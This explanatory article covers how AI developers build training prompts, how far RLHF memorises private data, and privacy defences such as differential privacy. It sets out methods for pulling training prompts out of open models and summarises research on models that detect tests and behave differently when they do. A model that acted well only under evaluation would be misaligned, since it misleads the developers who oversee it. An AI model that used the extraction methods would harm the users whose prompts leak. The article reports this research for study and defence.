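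The prompts still have a human origin, because Llama 3 learned what users ask from its training. Meta trained its chat version on more than 10 million examples, which it has not published. Developers often train a model to predict only the answers, not the user's messages, but *Magpie*'s method works even on models trained that way. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models keep an "implicit memorization" of the mix of prompts they saw, but leave this for others to test. If they are right, a developer that uses this method on its own chat model would recover a mix of prompts close to the one in the model's earlier training, which would reflect any customers' prompts used there. The generator could also repeat some training examples word for word.

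### Nemotron-4 340B: prompts from lists of topics

When the larger Llama 3 model wrote prompts without guidance, over half were requests for information. NVIDIA wanted to control the mix of prompts for Nemotron-4 340B, an open model with 340 billion parameters. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company built prompts from lists of topics, tasks and constraints.

Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, listed broad topics and then narrower ones within them. People added some more, bringing the list to 3,000. Mixtral then wrote questions on each topic and, because these were usually very short, rewrote them in more detail. From the topic "composting", it might write "How does composting work?" and expand this to "How can someone in a small flat compost kitchen scraps without attracting flies?"

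NVIDIA had Mixtral do the same for writing tasks, such as essays and newsletters. For questions about a text, Mixtral received passages from web pages and wrote instructions such as a request for a summary. Maths problems started from 17,000 keywords, and programming problems from 12,000 keywords related to Python. Software then gave some of the prompts constraints that a program could check in the answer, such as a fixed number of paragraphs.

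NVIDIA trained an early version of Nemotron on data generated by Mixtral, then used that version instead of Mixtral to generate better data for training the next one. Each new model could surpass the one that generated its training data because NVIDIA was also improving the underlying model.

Some tasks had answers that a program could check. For the rest, NVIDIA first used a language model to choose between answers, then switched to a reward model. On a set of pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart, the reward model picked the better one 87% of the time and the language model 54%. NVIDIA had trained the reward model on human ratings, so people's judgements still shaped most of the comparisons, though no person saw those comparisons.

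NVIDIA says it needed only about 20,000 items of human-annotated data and that its methods generated over 98% of the data for this training. The training sets in the report add up to about 1.46 million examples, and 20,000 is 1.4% of that, so NVIDIA seems to count everything without human annotation as synthetic. Some of the examples without human annotation began with a prompt from a real person, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that a model wrote 98% of the prompts.

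### Chats from other companies' users

NVIDIA took some of Nemotron's prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and chatbots, to reflect what real users ask. For prompts with two turns, it took the first message from ShareGPT and had a model write the answer and the follow-up question. It left LMSYS prompts marked as potentially unsafe out of the example conversations but kept them for the comparisons, so that Nemotron would learn to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

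The human ratings behind Nemotron's reward model also relied on other people's chats. Over 95% of the roughly 10,000 prompts came from ShareGPT, according to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). NVIDIA's researchers sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from each, which made the set more varied but meant it no longer reflected what ShareGPT's users asked for most often.

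About 1,000 raters in the United States scored answers to these prompts. They rated each answer separately on five scales, including helpfulness and correctness, rather than choosing between two answers. At least three people scored every answer. Scoring consistently was difficult, as Ziegler and colleagues had found in 2019. Agreement on helpfulness began at 0.465, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.791 only after NVIDIA had clarified its guidelines and removed unreliable raters and disputed answers. The final dataset excludes about half of all the ratings.

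A company can therefore describe its training data as almost entirely synthetic while its reward model depends on what ChatGPT's users typed. Those users chose to share their chats, but someone who shares a chat about a colleague's illness does so without the colleague's consent. NVIDIA told raters to skip any prompt that contained names, addresses or other identifying details, but raters had to read those details to know which prompts to skip.

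### Faults in model-written prompts, and some remedies

Repetition gets worse as a set of prompts grows. According to Xu and colleagues, prompts that a model writes from examples are often too similar to those examples. To find repeats, they converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured its distance to the most similar other prompt. A very small distance can reveal the second request about the landlord's heating, which the word filter in *Self-Instruct* would miss.

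Removing repeated prompts doesn't add subjects that the model failed to cover. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) extended *Self-Instruct* by having the model list topics first and then write instructions for each one, much as NVIDIA did a year later. A model trained on prompts that neglect a subject can end up worse at it. After training on a filtered set of *Magpie*'s prompts, a Llama 3 model scored 48% on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, compared with 72% for Meta's own chat version. Xu and colleagues attributed the low score to the small share of reasoning tasks among their prompts. They had Llama 3 write 150,000 more prompts about maths, code and reasoning, and training on the combined set raised the score to 63%.

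Another way to widen the range of prompts is to give the model a persona, a description of an invented person whose questions it should write. The model will write a different prompt about pensions as a 58-year-old bus driver than as a student in her first job. Earlier work drew personas from web pages. NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a set of personas that follows census and administrative statistics, so ages and places appear in realistic proportions. NVIDIA used the American personas to generate training data for general chat and safety.

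*DeepPersona* (2025) argues that personas are often shallow, because most rest on a few traits or a short template. Realistic personas also don't guarantee realistic questions, since a census records how many people drive buses but not what they ask a chatbot. NVIDIA reports that personas helped the Japanese company NTT DATA expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and that training on them raised a model's accuracy from 15.3% to 79.3%. That is a large gain over no training, but it doesn't show how well the same number of real legal questions would have worked.

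Model-written prompts can also be too easy. NVIDIA had Mixtral answer its synthetic prompts and real users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and NVIDIA's reward model gave the answers to the synthetic prompts higher scores for helpfulness. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* concludes that the real users' prompts were harder and more complex on average. Some of the users' prompts may instead have been less clear, which would also lower the scores.

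One remedy is to keep only prompts that a model often gets wrong, but a low success rate can mean either that a problem is hard or that it makes no sense. *SPARQ* (2025), which had a model generate reasoning problems, found that those with the lowest success rates were the least likely to be valid. Keeping the harder problems improved results by only 0.075% with a smaller dataset and made them worse with a larger one. Surprisingly, training on the invalid problems did not seem to do much harm.

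A model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers get the same score. Suppose it names the capital of France eight times and every answer scores 0.9. No answer is better than another, so there is no comparison to learn from. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that measures each answer against the average for its prompt, doesn't help either, because 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for all eight. A developer can drop such prompts to save computation.

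*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) applies a filter called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), in which a model answers each prompt several times and the lowest score a reward model gives those answers becomes the prompt's score. If the answers to one prompt score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and those to another all score 0.7, RIP ranks the second prompt higher, while a filter that selects for differences in score would keep the first. A very bad answer can be a sign of a confusing prompt, but a hard prompt can produce one too, so RIP may also remove useful hard prompts.

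Wording is harder to fix with a filter. When a model played the user in NVIDIA's simulated conversations, it wrote polite phrases that real users tend to leave out, such as thanks for the previous answer. NVIDIA deleted these phrases, which removes one sign that a model wrote the text. But deleting them doesn't reproduce the lack of context in a request like "start with where", which OpenAI gives as an example of the prompts its raters had to interpret.

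### Testing model-written prompts against real ones

Yu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained the same model on real and model-written prompts under nearly the same conditions. The real prompts came from WildChat. One set of model-written prompts came from the *Self-Instruct* method, and another from the researchers' own method. In their method, the model reads two example prompts, lists what they have in common, plans a new prompt and writes it. Both examples came from the same category, because combining a storytelling prompt with a coding prompt, for example, could give unnatural results.

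For each set, they built 5,000 comparisons and trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on them using DPO. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a public reward model selected the chosen and rejected ones, with an adjustment to stop it from favouring long answers. The researchers then tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The figures are average win rates from two judges:

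| Training prompts | Without RIP | With RIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real prompts from WildChat | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9% | 54.7% |

The model's average was 27.1% before this training, so any of the three sources was far better than none. Real prompts and those from *Self-Instruct* gave similar results. Filtering helped the real prompts most, perhaps because they were noisier, and put them slightly ahead of *Self-Instruct*. The planning step made a bigger difference. When both sets were filtered, prompts from the newer method led to scores 4 points higher on average than real prompts did, and 1.1 to 5.6 points higher on the individual tests.

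The filter gave the model-written prompts one advantage, because the researchers generated 32 candidates from each pair of examples and kept the best, which nobody can do with a real user's request. Even without the filter, the new method's prompts beat the filtered WildChat prompts by 3.2 points. In another version of the experiment, where the model wrote fresh answers during training, the filtered model-written prompts scored 67.1%, compared with 63.1% for unfiltered WildChat prompts.

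This is good evidence that model-written prompts can match or beat real ones in training, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without real people's prompts, because the model worked from 4,000 filtered prompts by WildChat's users. There is also a privacy risk. The model was instructed to list elements of two people's messages and build a similar prompt from them, so a distinctive detail could survive in the new prompt. Training a generator with differential privacy can limit how much any one person's message affects its output, but Yu and colleagues did not use it.

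The judges and the reward model were also language models, so the results don't show what people would have preferred. WildChat's users aren't any particular company's customers, so a developer whose customers mostly want help with tax forms might gain more from those customers' prompts than from WildChat's, rewritten by a model or not.

For tasks with checkable answers, Yu and colleagues compared their prompts with s1k, a small public set of difficult reasoning questions. A program supplied the reward, so training needed no reward model or rater. Training on 893 questions from s1k gave an average accuracy of 44.6% on four tests of maths and science. An equal number of model-written questions gave 54.2%, and 10,000 of them gave 58.7%. A filter had removed any model-written question where the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave when writing the question. Here too, the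 examples used to write the new questions came from s1k itself.

Real prompts also worked better in another experiment. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on prompts from several sources. Prompts from WildChat worked better than those from UltraFeedback, a public collection the paper considers relatively simple, and better than a broad mixture with many maths problems and attempts to get around safety training. The paper concludes that harder and more conversational prompts help most. Because the sets differed in subject and difficulty as well as origin, the experiment can't show that the prompts helped because real people had written them.

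The results in *Magpie* look more favourable to model-written prompts but are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of a Llama 3 model on 300,000 of their filtered conversations and another on 652,000 conversations from WildChat. On AlpacaEval 2, after adjusting for length, the Magpie copy won 25.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and the WildChat copy won 14.6%. But Llama 3 had written the answers in the Magpie set, while ChatGPT had written those in WildChat. Both copies were trained to imitate the answers, so better answers could explain the whole difference.

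A comparison in *HelpSteer2* has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a reward model on different datasets and tested how often it identified the better answer. It scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, which has prompts from ShareGPT, and 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF, which has prompts written by raters. But HelpSteer2 also had newer answers and at least three raters per answer. The model scored only 66.1% after training on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, which had prompts about business tasks and one rater per answer. The quality of the ratings may therefore matter as much as who wrote the prompts.

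### Can a model tell that a prompt is artificial?

Even good model-written prompts may be recognisable as artificial. Research on this has focused on whether models recognise tests, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would mislead its developers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models' internal activity differs between tests and real use, although nobody had trained them to tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of six models. For each model, it scored a random test prompt higher than a random prompt from real use more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described real use still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that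 they were in a test, and the wording of the prompts seemed to be one of the clues. None of these experiments trained a model on artificial prompts and then measured how it treated real ones. But if a model can tell them apart, training on artificial prompts could improve its answers to requests that look artificial more than its answers to customers. Testing it on in-house prompts would hide the problem, because those would look artificial too.

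## Google DeepMind's test of what a trained model repeats

Customers' prompts don't look artificial, but a model trained on them may later repeat them to someone else. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and Google measured how this risk changes between stages of training. They studied models that suggest code while a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key, or rejects it by typing something else. Each choice is a judgement that the company could train on, but the code around it may be confidential.

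### What counts as memorised

The usual test for memorisation is to give a model the start of a training example and check whether its output matches the rest. Code-completion models fill gaps, so Pappu and colleagues supplied the code before and after a missing piece and compared the model's suggestion with the original. The model always chose the most likely next token, a method called greedy decoding, so each prompt had one fixed answer.

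A near-copy counted as a match if its edit distance from the original was at most 0.1. This distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. One file path in the experiment, "/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX", has 46 characters. Changing the final X to a Y gives a distance of 1/46, or 0.02, which counts as a match. Changing MeganCollins to SarahMiller takes nine edits, a distance of 0.20, which is over the limit.

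A model can produce a match without having memorised the example, since any competent model will close the bracket after "range(10". The researchers therefore counted an example as memorised only if a control model that had never seen it failed to produce a match. They also excluded originals shorter than 10 tokens and cases where the model could have copied the answer from the surrounding code.

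Ideally, each example would have its own control model, trained on everything except that example. That would have cost too much, so the test used a single control model trained on none of the examples. It may therefore overcount memorized examples. If fifty programs in the set contain a similar line, a model can learn the line from the other forty-nine, while the control model has seen none of them and will probably fail to produce it.

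### Programs with planted file paths

For the test, the researchers had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write 6,554 Python programs rather than use customers' code. The programs were for tasks such as encrypting a message, and each was meant to use an invented software library called "legitimate_crypto", so that the models couldn't have seen code for it before.

Of these programs, 2,992 opened a file. In 1,489 of them, the researchers replaced the file's path with one of 100 invented paths that resembled personal data, like the one with Megan Collins's name, so each invented path appeared in about 15 programs. They labelled these completions as good and the completions in the other 1,503, which kept their original paths, as bad. This taught the reward model to favour paths with people's names, which made a leak more likely. In the roughly 3,500 programs that didn't open a file, the missing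 piece was a random line of code, and the researchers labelled all of these completions as good.

The reward model therefore learned from single completions marked good or bad rather than from comparisons. The experiment shows how text might pass through RLHF, but it doesn't include the human judgements RLHF normally relies on.

### Results at each stage

Pappu and colleagues first trained Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, to imitate the programs directly. In a separate run, they used the completed programs only to train the reward model, then trained the language model with reinforcement learning, giving it the programs' prompts but never the missing pieces. They also tried IPO, a form of direct preference learning, on two sizes of Gemma, Google's family of open models.

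| How the programs were used | Random lines memorised | Planted paths repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model training, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, 2 billion parameters | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, 7 billion parameters | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The large difference between direct fine-tuning and reward model training is partly due to the settings. Direct fine-tuning made 18 passes through the data, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was more than a thousand times higher than in reinforcement learning. The two methods normally need different rates, but this fine-tuning seems to have been aggressive enough to damage the model. The fine-tuned model solved 51% of single-line completion problems in a test, while the control model, which had gentler training on different data, solved 71%. A developer who cared about quality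 would probably fine-tune less aggressively, and the model might then memorise less.

The 50% figure for planted paths also depends on repetition, since each path appeared in about 15 programs. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research consistently found more memorisation when training data contained more repeats. A customer's password or home address may appear only once, so the 50% figure is a poor estimate for such details.

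The researchers separately tested whether the trained model had memorised the prompts used in reinforcement learning. They gave it 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50. After 70 passes through the prompts, it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of them, even with the weakest KL penalty tested. Raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled the memorisation rate measured after 14 passes.

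A small percentage can still mean many prompts. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,144 customer prompts, and 0.5% of that is about 156. This only illustrates scale, because OpenAI's model, prompts and settings differed from Google DeepMind's.

The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Gemini Pro, a larger model. It memorised slightly more of the reinforcement learning prompts, but still under 1%. They also trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, the conversations Anthropic collected from its raters, and again found very little memorisation in the final model. This suggests the result isn't limited to code. But HH-RLHF had been public since 2022, so Gemini Pro might already have been trained on some of it. The control model would then repeat those passages too, and the test wouldn't count them.

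### Why a score carries so little text

Direct fine-tuning gives the model the correct next token at every position, so a ten-token path provides ten corrections towards the same text on each pass through the data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and receives a single score for all of it. Even if a reward model has learned to favour Megan Collins's folder, it can reward the path only after the language model has written it.

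If the language model had a one-in-100 chance of guessing each of the ten tokens, it would write the full path about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice the reward would never reinforce that path. Text that only resembled the path might also score well, but the score wouldn't show which name was missing.

In one run with a weak KL penalty, the language model learned to answer every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in these programs, and the researchers had labelled all the random lines as good, so the reward model had probably learned to associate comments with a high score. The language model picked up this general pattern without learning what any particular comment contained. The researchers then used a reward model trained only on the programs that opened files, again with a weak penalty, and found no clear case of a repeated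 path.

### The KL penalty can preserve what a model has memorised

The KL penalty lowers a model's reward for writing something that the starting model would almost never write. If text with a one-in-10²⁰ chance under the starting model became certain, its log-ratio would be about 46. The penalty would then deduct 23 from the reward if its strength, β, were 0.5, but only 0.23 if β were 0.005.

If the starting model has already memorised the path, however, it incurs no penalty for repeating it, which discourages the model from changing its answer. Pappu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on the programs and then running reinforcement learning on other data. The fine-tuned model repeated planted paths in 54.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% with β at 0.5, but fell to 46.8% at 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.005.

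The setting that produced the lowest figure also lowered the model's score for single-line completion from 51% to 22%, so the model may have stopped repeating paths partly because it had become worse at completing code in general.

According to the abstract, examples memorised in fine-tuning will "in the majority of cases" remain memorised after RLHF. This is true of the planted paths at the two stronger penalties, but not of the random lines. The fine-tuned model had memorised 319 random lines, and only 43–47% of them stayed memorised after RLHF, whatever the penalty. "Often" would be more accurate than "in the majority of cases".

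A developer can't rely on reinforcement learning to remove private text that a model memorised earlier. OpenAI used few of InstructGPT's customer prompts in demonstrations for direct fine-tuning, but each of those prompts may have carried more risk than one used in the later stages.

### Is direct preference learning riskier?

IPO memorised about as many random lines as direct fine-tuning. This makes sense because IPO's loss uses the probability of the chosen answer's exact text, so training can make that text more likely token by token. RLHF trains only the reward model on the chosen answer. Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is the safer way to train on sensitive preferences.

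The planted paths provide much less support for this conclusion. The model trained with IPO repeated 0.6% of them, compared with 0% for RLHF and 50% for direct fine-tuning. The researchers don't explain why the IPO model memorised so many random lines and so few paths. It may be because IPO can widen the gap between two answers by making the rejected one less likely, without making the chosen one likely enough for the model to write it.

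The RLHF and IPO runs also used different starting models and controls. The RLHF runs used Gemini Nano-1, with a control model fine-tuned on public code. The IPO runs used Gemma, with the original Gemma models as controls. The Gemma controls hadn't received the same preparation for completing code, so they may have failed on lines that a better-prepared control could have guessed, which would inflate IPO's figures. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.9% and 18%, but a fair comparison would use the same starting model and control for both methods. The researchers didn't test DPO, the more widely known method.

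### Should users' data go into the reward model?

Because so little passed through the reward model, Pappu and colleagues suggested in the 2024 version of their paper that developers could include data collected from users in its training, which would make the reward more representative of what users want. In the peer-reviewed 2025 version, they still suggest using "sensitive and/or proprietary data" for the reward model, but they left out the sentence about users.

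The suggestion is reasonable if the only concern is that the finished assistant will repeat users' text. A developer could then train the reward model on customers' prompts and choices, and use prompts written by raters or models for the other stages, so that the assistant would learn from customers' preferences without training directly on their words.

But the company would still have to store the data, and if raters supplied the comparisons, they would have to read users' messages. The test measured whether the finished model repeated data nearly verbatim, not what raters, staff or intruders might see.

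The reward model may also retain information about the people behind the comparisons. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two public collections of conversations in which the users themselves had judged the answers. They trained 25 copies on different samples, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 copies and missing for the other five. If the copies trained on a comparison gave the user's choice an average probability of 95%, and the others gave it 60%, the memorisation score would be the difference, 0.35.

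The reward models memorised many easy comparisons, in which users strongly preferred one answer, instead of using that capacity only for difficult ones. They also picked up features of the people in the data. In one collection, leaving the comparisons of people with at most a secondary education out of the training data made the models much worse at predicting those people's choices. The collection's makers had recruited nearly all of this group in a separate round, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or choice of topics. They conclude that the reward models had memorised this trait through the group's prompts and preferences.

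This is evidence that a reward model can reflect who supplied its training data. It does not show that anyone can recover a user's messages from the model. The risk is greater if the developer releases the reward model, as happened with Skywork-Reward-V2, because outsiders can then test it directly.

### Getting training prompts out of open models

Pappu and colleagues had the training examples and used part of each one as the prompt. Someone without the examples can instead try the method from *Magpie*, which gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, then searched the models' published training data for the closest match to each output.

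The researchers generated a million texts with OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and compared them with the 939,000 examples used to fine-tune it. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One generated maths problem matched a training example except for some of the multiple-choice options and small changes in layout. Its embedding similarity was 0.986, but its character-by-character similarity was 0.699, below the usual cut-off of 0.9. The researchers conservatively estimated that matching characters would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data they could extract.

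This doesn't mean that Pappu and colleagues' figures are ten times too low. Some of the missed matches were copies surrounded by extra text, and they allowed for this by sliding the original along the model's answer to find the closest fit. They also used a control model, which Barbero and colleagues did not. Without one, a close match may mean only that the model has learned to write a common type of maths question.

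Embeddings can also overstate the privacy risk. One match above the researchers' threshold of 0.95 was a set of equations with the same layout as a training example but different numbers. Such output is useful to a competitor who wants to copy the training data, which was the researchers' main concern, but the details matter more for privacy. Suppose a customer writes that she owes her sister €4,300. If the model later produces a message about owing a brother €5,100, it has revealed little about her. But it would reveal her secret if it kept the sister and the €4,300 and rewrote everything else, and a test that compares characters could miss this.

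Barbero and colleagues also found exact copies of reinforcement learning prompts among 100,000 texts generated by Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with 7 billion parameters that learned from maths problems with checkable answers. The model repeated a number of its training problems, then solved them. Reinforcement learning had also made many of its training prompts more likely, in some cases raising the probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, or about once in 100,000 attempts.

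Pappu and colleagues' test with greedy decoding could easily miss a prompt this rare, because it checks only the most likely continuation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* similarly criticises most memorisation research for relying on greedy decoding or a single attempt, which may not reflect how people use models. A popular product answers far more than 100,000 messages, but its users normally can't make it start writing in the user's turn. Barbero and colleagues' method requires control over the conversation format, which users have with open models but usually not with commercial services. They note that earlier work suggests a similar attack on a closed model may be possible.

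It is still unclear why reinforcement learning makes prompts more likely when it rewards only the answers. Barbero and colleagues tentatively suggest that any training on answers can have this effect, because the model uses the same parameters to generate prompts and answers. An adjustment that makes an answer more likely can therefore make its prompt more likely too.

Diffusion language models may allow other attacks because they can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, not just at the end. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) includes a test of whether someone who knows a model's answer can recover the private prompt it answers.

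### Traces of prompts the model doesn't repeat

A model's answers can also be evidence that a prompt was in its training data, even if they repeat none of it. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If a model solved a problem twice in ten attempts before training and nine times afterwards, that problem was more likely to have been in the training set. The paper also measured how much the model's answers had changed, because training can alter its approach even to problems it never solves.

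The method gave a random training prompt a higher score than a random unused prompt about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It worked less well on problems the model was already good at before this training, because the training then had little to change. The tester needs the candidate prompt, the trained model's parameters and a copy of the model from before this training. Liu and colleagues say the method doesn't directly extend to training on subjective preferences, because the tester also needs a way to check the answers.

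Even on tasks with checkable answers, reinforcement learning can leave only a faint trace of the problems used in training. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) mixed 64 test problems into 640 reinforcement learning prompts and kept another 64 out. After training, the model solved 17.0% of the included problems and 8.8% of the others. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, but with so few problems the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. Direct fine-tuning left a much stronger trace. The paper attributes the difference to the reinforcement learning reward, which never refers to the text of the reference answer.

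A trace can matter to a customer when the prompt is revealing. An employer who suspects that an employee asked a chatbot about a planned lawsuit might look for a trace to confirm it, but would first have to guess the prompt's wording closely. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes a defence for tasks whose answers can be checked. It uses differential privacy to limit how much adding or removing any one prompt can change the trained model. The limit applies only to single prompts, so someone who contributed fifty would need a separate, wider guarantee.

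### Model-written prompts can repeat customers' prompts

Xu and colleagues suspected that chat models retain the mix of prompts they were trained on. Barbero and colleagues' results support this and show that models can also memorize individual prompts. If a company trains a chat model on customers' conversations and then has it write "synthetic" prompts for the next model, some of those prompts may be close copies of what customers typed.

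The next model could then learn customers' text through direct fine-tuning, the riskiest route. The reward model in Pappu and colleagues' experiment passed on almost nothing, but a generator writes out whole prompts, and developers often fine-tune models directly on generated prompts and answers.

Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 examples extracted from an OLMo model, and compared it with one trained on the original data. The model trained on extracted data scored higher on school maths problems (78% compared with 74%) but lower on a test of following precise instructions (50% compared with 66%). Most other results were close. The extracted examples kept much of the value of the originals, probably in part because of the same close resemblance that makes them a leak of the training data.

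Before using such prompts, a developer can compare them with the customers' originals and remove close matches. Checking only for shared wording would miss a rewritten message that kept the sister and the €4,300, so the developer would also need to compare meanings. The check can't catch copies of prompts that the company has already deleted, so the company has to keep the customers' prompts until the new set is finished.

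## Synthetic prompts that match real use: Google's experiment and Apple's system

Raters may read a user's prompt before training on the comparisons begins, even if the trained model never repeats it. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024; not the Yu behind *CoT-Self-Instruct*) present a method developed at Google Research that is meant to remove this risk. A model learns the mix of users' prompts and writes substitutes. Only the substitutes go to raters and into the final model's training. Apple uses a related method to learn what its customers' emails are about without collecting the emails.

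### What raters can see

To find out how much personal information people type into chatbots, Yu and colleagues examined a public set of conversations from Chatbot Arena. Its publishers had already tried to remove every conversation that identified someone. After dropping duplicates and very short prompts, the researchers had 12,472 prompts left. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to flag real people's names, places, organisations, job titles, dates, and identifiers such as phone numbers. It flagged more than 6,000 passages, and over 20% of the prompts contained at least one.

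Many of these were false alarms, such as the name of a character in *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers checked 150 flagged passages of each kind and judged 21% (names) to 41% (job titles) of them sensitive. At those rates, 6,000 flags would include roughly 1,200 to 2,500 sensitive passages. The true number could be higher, because the researchers didn't look for details that GPT-3.5 had missed. A job title or a date reveals little by itself, but people often give several such details at once. One person who wanted a professional profile gave an employer, a location and a 19-year history of promotions. Another pasted in a medical report and asked for the date of treatment.

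*Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), a Fortune article, summarises Business Insider's interviews with four contractors who reviewed chats with Meta's AI. They said they had seen similar material, including real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that some users had sent selfies or explicit photos. They also said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in comparable work for other companies.

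Meta told Fortune that it limits the personal information contractors see, but lets them see some of it for personalisation projects. Meta itself sometimes gave contractors users' names, locations and hobbies, according to The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*, which draws on the same Business Insider report. Filtering what users type wouldn't remove these details, because Meta adds them separately.

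Four contractors can't show how common this is, though Meta doesn't dispute that contractors review chats. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident, but it relies on news coverage, so it isn't separate confirmation. The practice is also older than chatbots. Smith recalls a 2019 Guardian report that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, and a Bloomberg report that thousands of Amazon's workers reviewed clips from Alexa. OpenAI's contractors now grade ChatGPT conversations in much the same way.

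Raters who write prompts may reveal their own private details. Someone who has to think of varied requests all day may paste in her tenancy agreement or ask about her son's asthma, because real problems are easier to write about than invented ones. Yu and colleagues counted personal details only in users' prompts, so their figures don't show whether raters' prompts contain fewer.

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that human feedback can also disclose private beliefs. If a rater compares fifty pairs of answers about immigration, her choices may give a fair idea of her politics. The company that pays her usually knows who she is, while a chatbot user may be anonymous.

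### Why removing personal details is not enough

OpenAI's filter for InstructGPT relied on human annotators, who had to read personal information in order to remove it. Software can remove it without showing the text to anyone, but it misses some. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 did far better than existing tools but still missed some personal information in more than 20% of documents.

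Even a filter that caught every name and number would leave other clues to who wrote a prompt. Suppose someone writes, "I run the only bakery in my village and my business partner has just been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. How do I suggest buying her out?" The message contains no name, address or date, but anyone from the village would know who wrote it. To hide the writer's identity, a filter would have to remove the bakery, the village and perhaps the illness, and the model would learn little from what remained.

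### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy doesn't depend on recognising sensitive text. It limits how much any one record can change the output of a computation, whatever the record contains. Let D be a set of prompts and D′ the same set with one prompt added or removed. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

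Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ were both zero, the prompt would not affect the probability of any outcome. A larger ε allows a greater effect. The researchers used overall values of 2.91 and 5.98 for ε, which allow one prompt to multiply a probability by up to about 18 and 395, respectively. They set δ, a small extra allowance, at one in two million.

Suppose a generator trained without a certain prompt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of writing a particular sentence. Ignoring δ, adding that prompt to the training data can raise the chance to at most 18 in 10,000 when ε is 2.91, or 395 in 10,000 (about 4%) when ε is 5.98.

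The limit also applies to someone trying to find out whether a prompt was in the training data. An employer who is 1% sure at first could become at most about 16% sure if ε is 2.91, but up to 80% sure if ε is 5.98. These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less. But a company that says only that it uses differential privacy hasn't revealed how strong its guarantee is.

In this experiment the guarantee covers a single prompt, not everything a user wrote. ε grows in proportion to the number of prompts a person contributes. With two prompts, it rises from 2.91 to 5.82 and the possible ratio from 18 to 337. With ten, the ratio exceeds four trillion, so the guarantee is worthless. The same problem arises when fifty employees each mention the same unreleased product. Yu and colleagues removed prompts that repeated another prompt or shared a long phrase with it, but they didn't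 group prompts by person. To protect everything a user wrote to the same standard, a developer would need to add more noise, limit the number of prompts per person, or both.

### Training the generator with noise

The real prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection that NVIDIA also used for Nemotron. Yu and colleagues kept only the first message of each English conversation. They excluded conversations that a moderation tool had marked as inappropriate or in which the collection's makers had blacked out a name. They also removed over 16,000 prompts that followed two templates about writing for the chemical industry. This left about 200,000 prompts, of which they used 180,000 for training. The generator was therefore not trained on follow-up messages, prompts in other languages or some of the most sensitive requests.

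The generator was a version of Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters. Meta finished collecting LLaMA's training data before the users wrote these prompts, so the model couldn't already have learned them.

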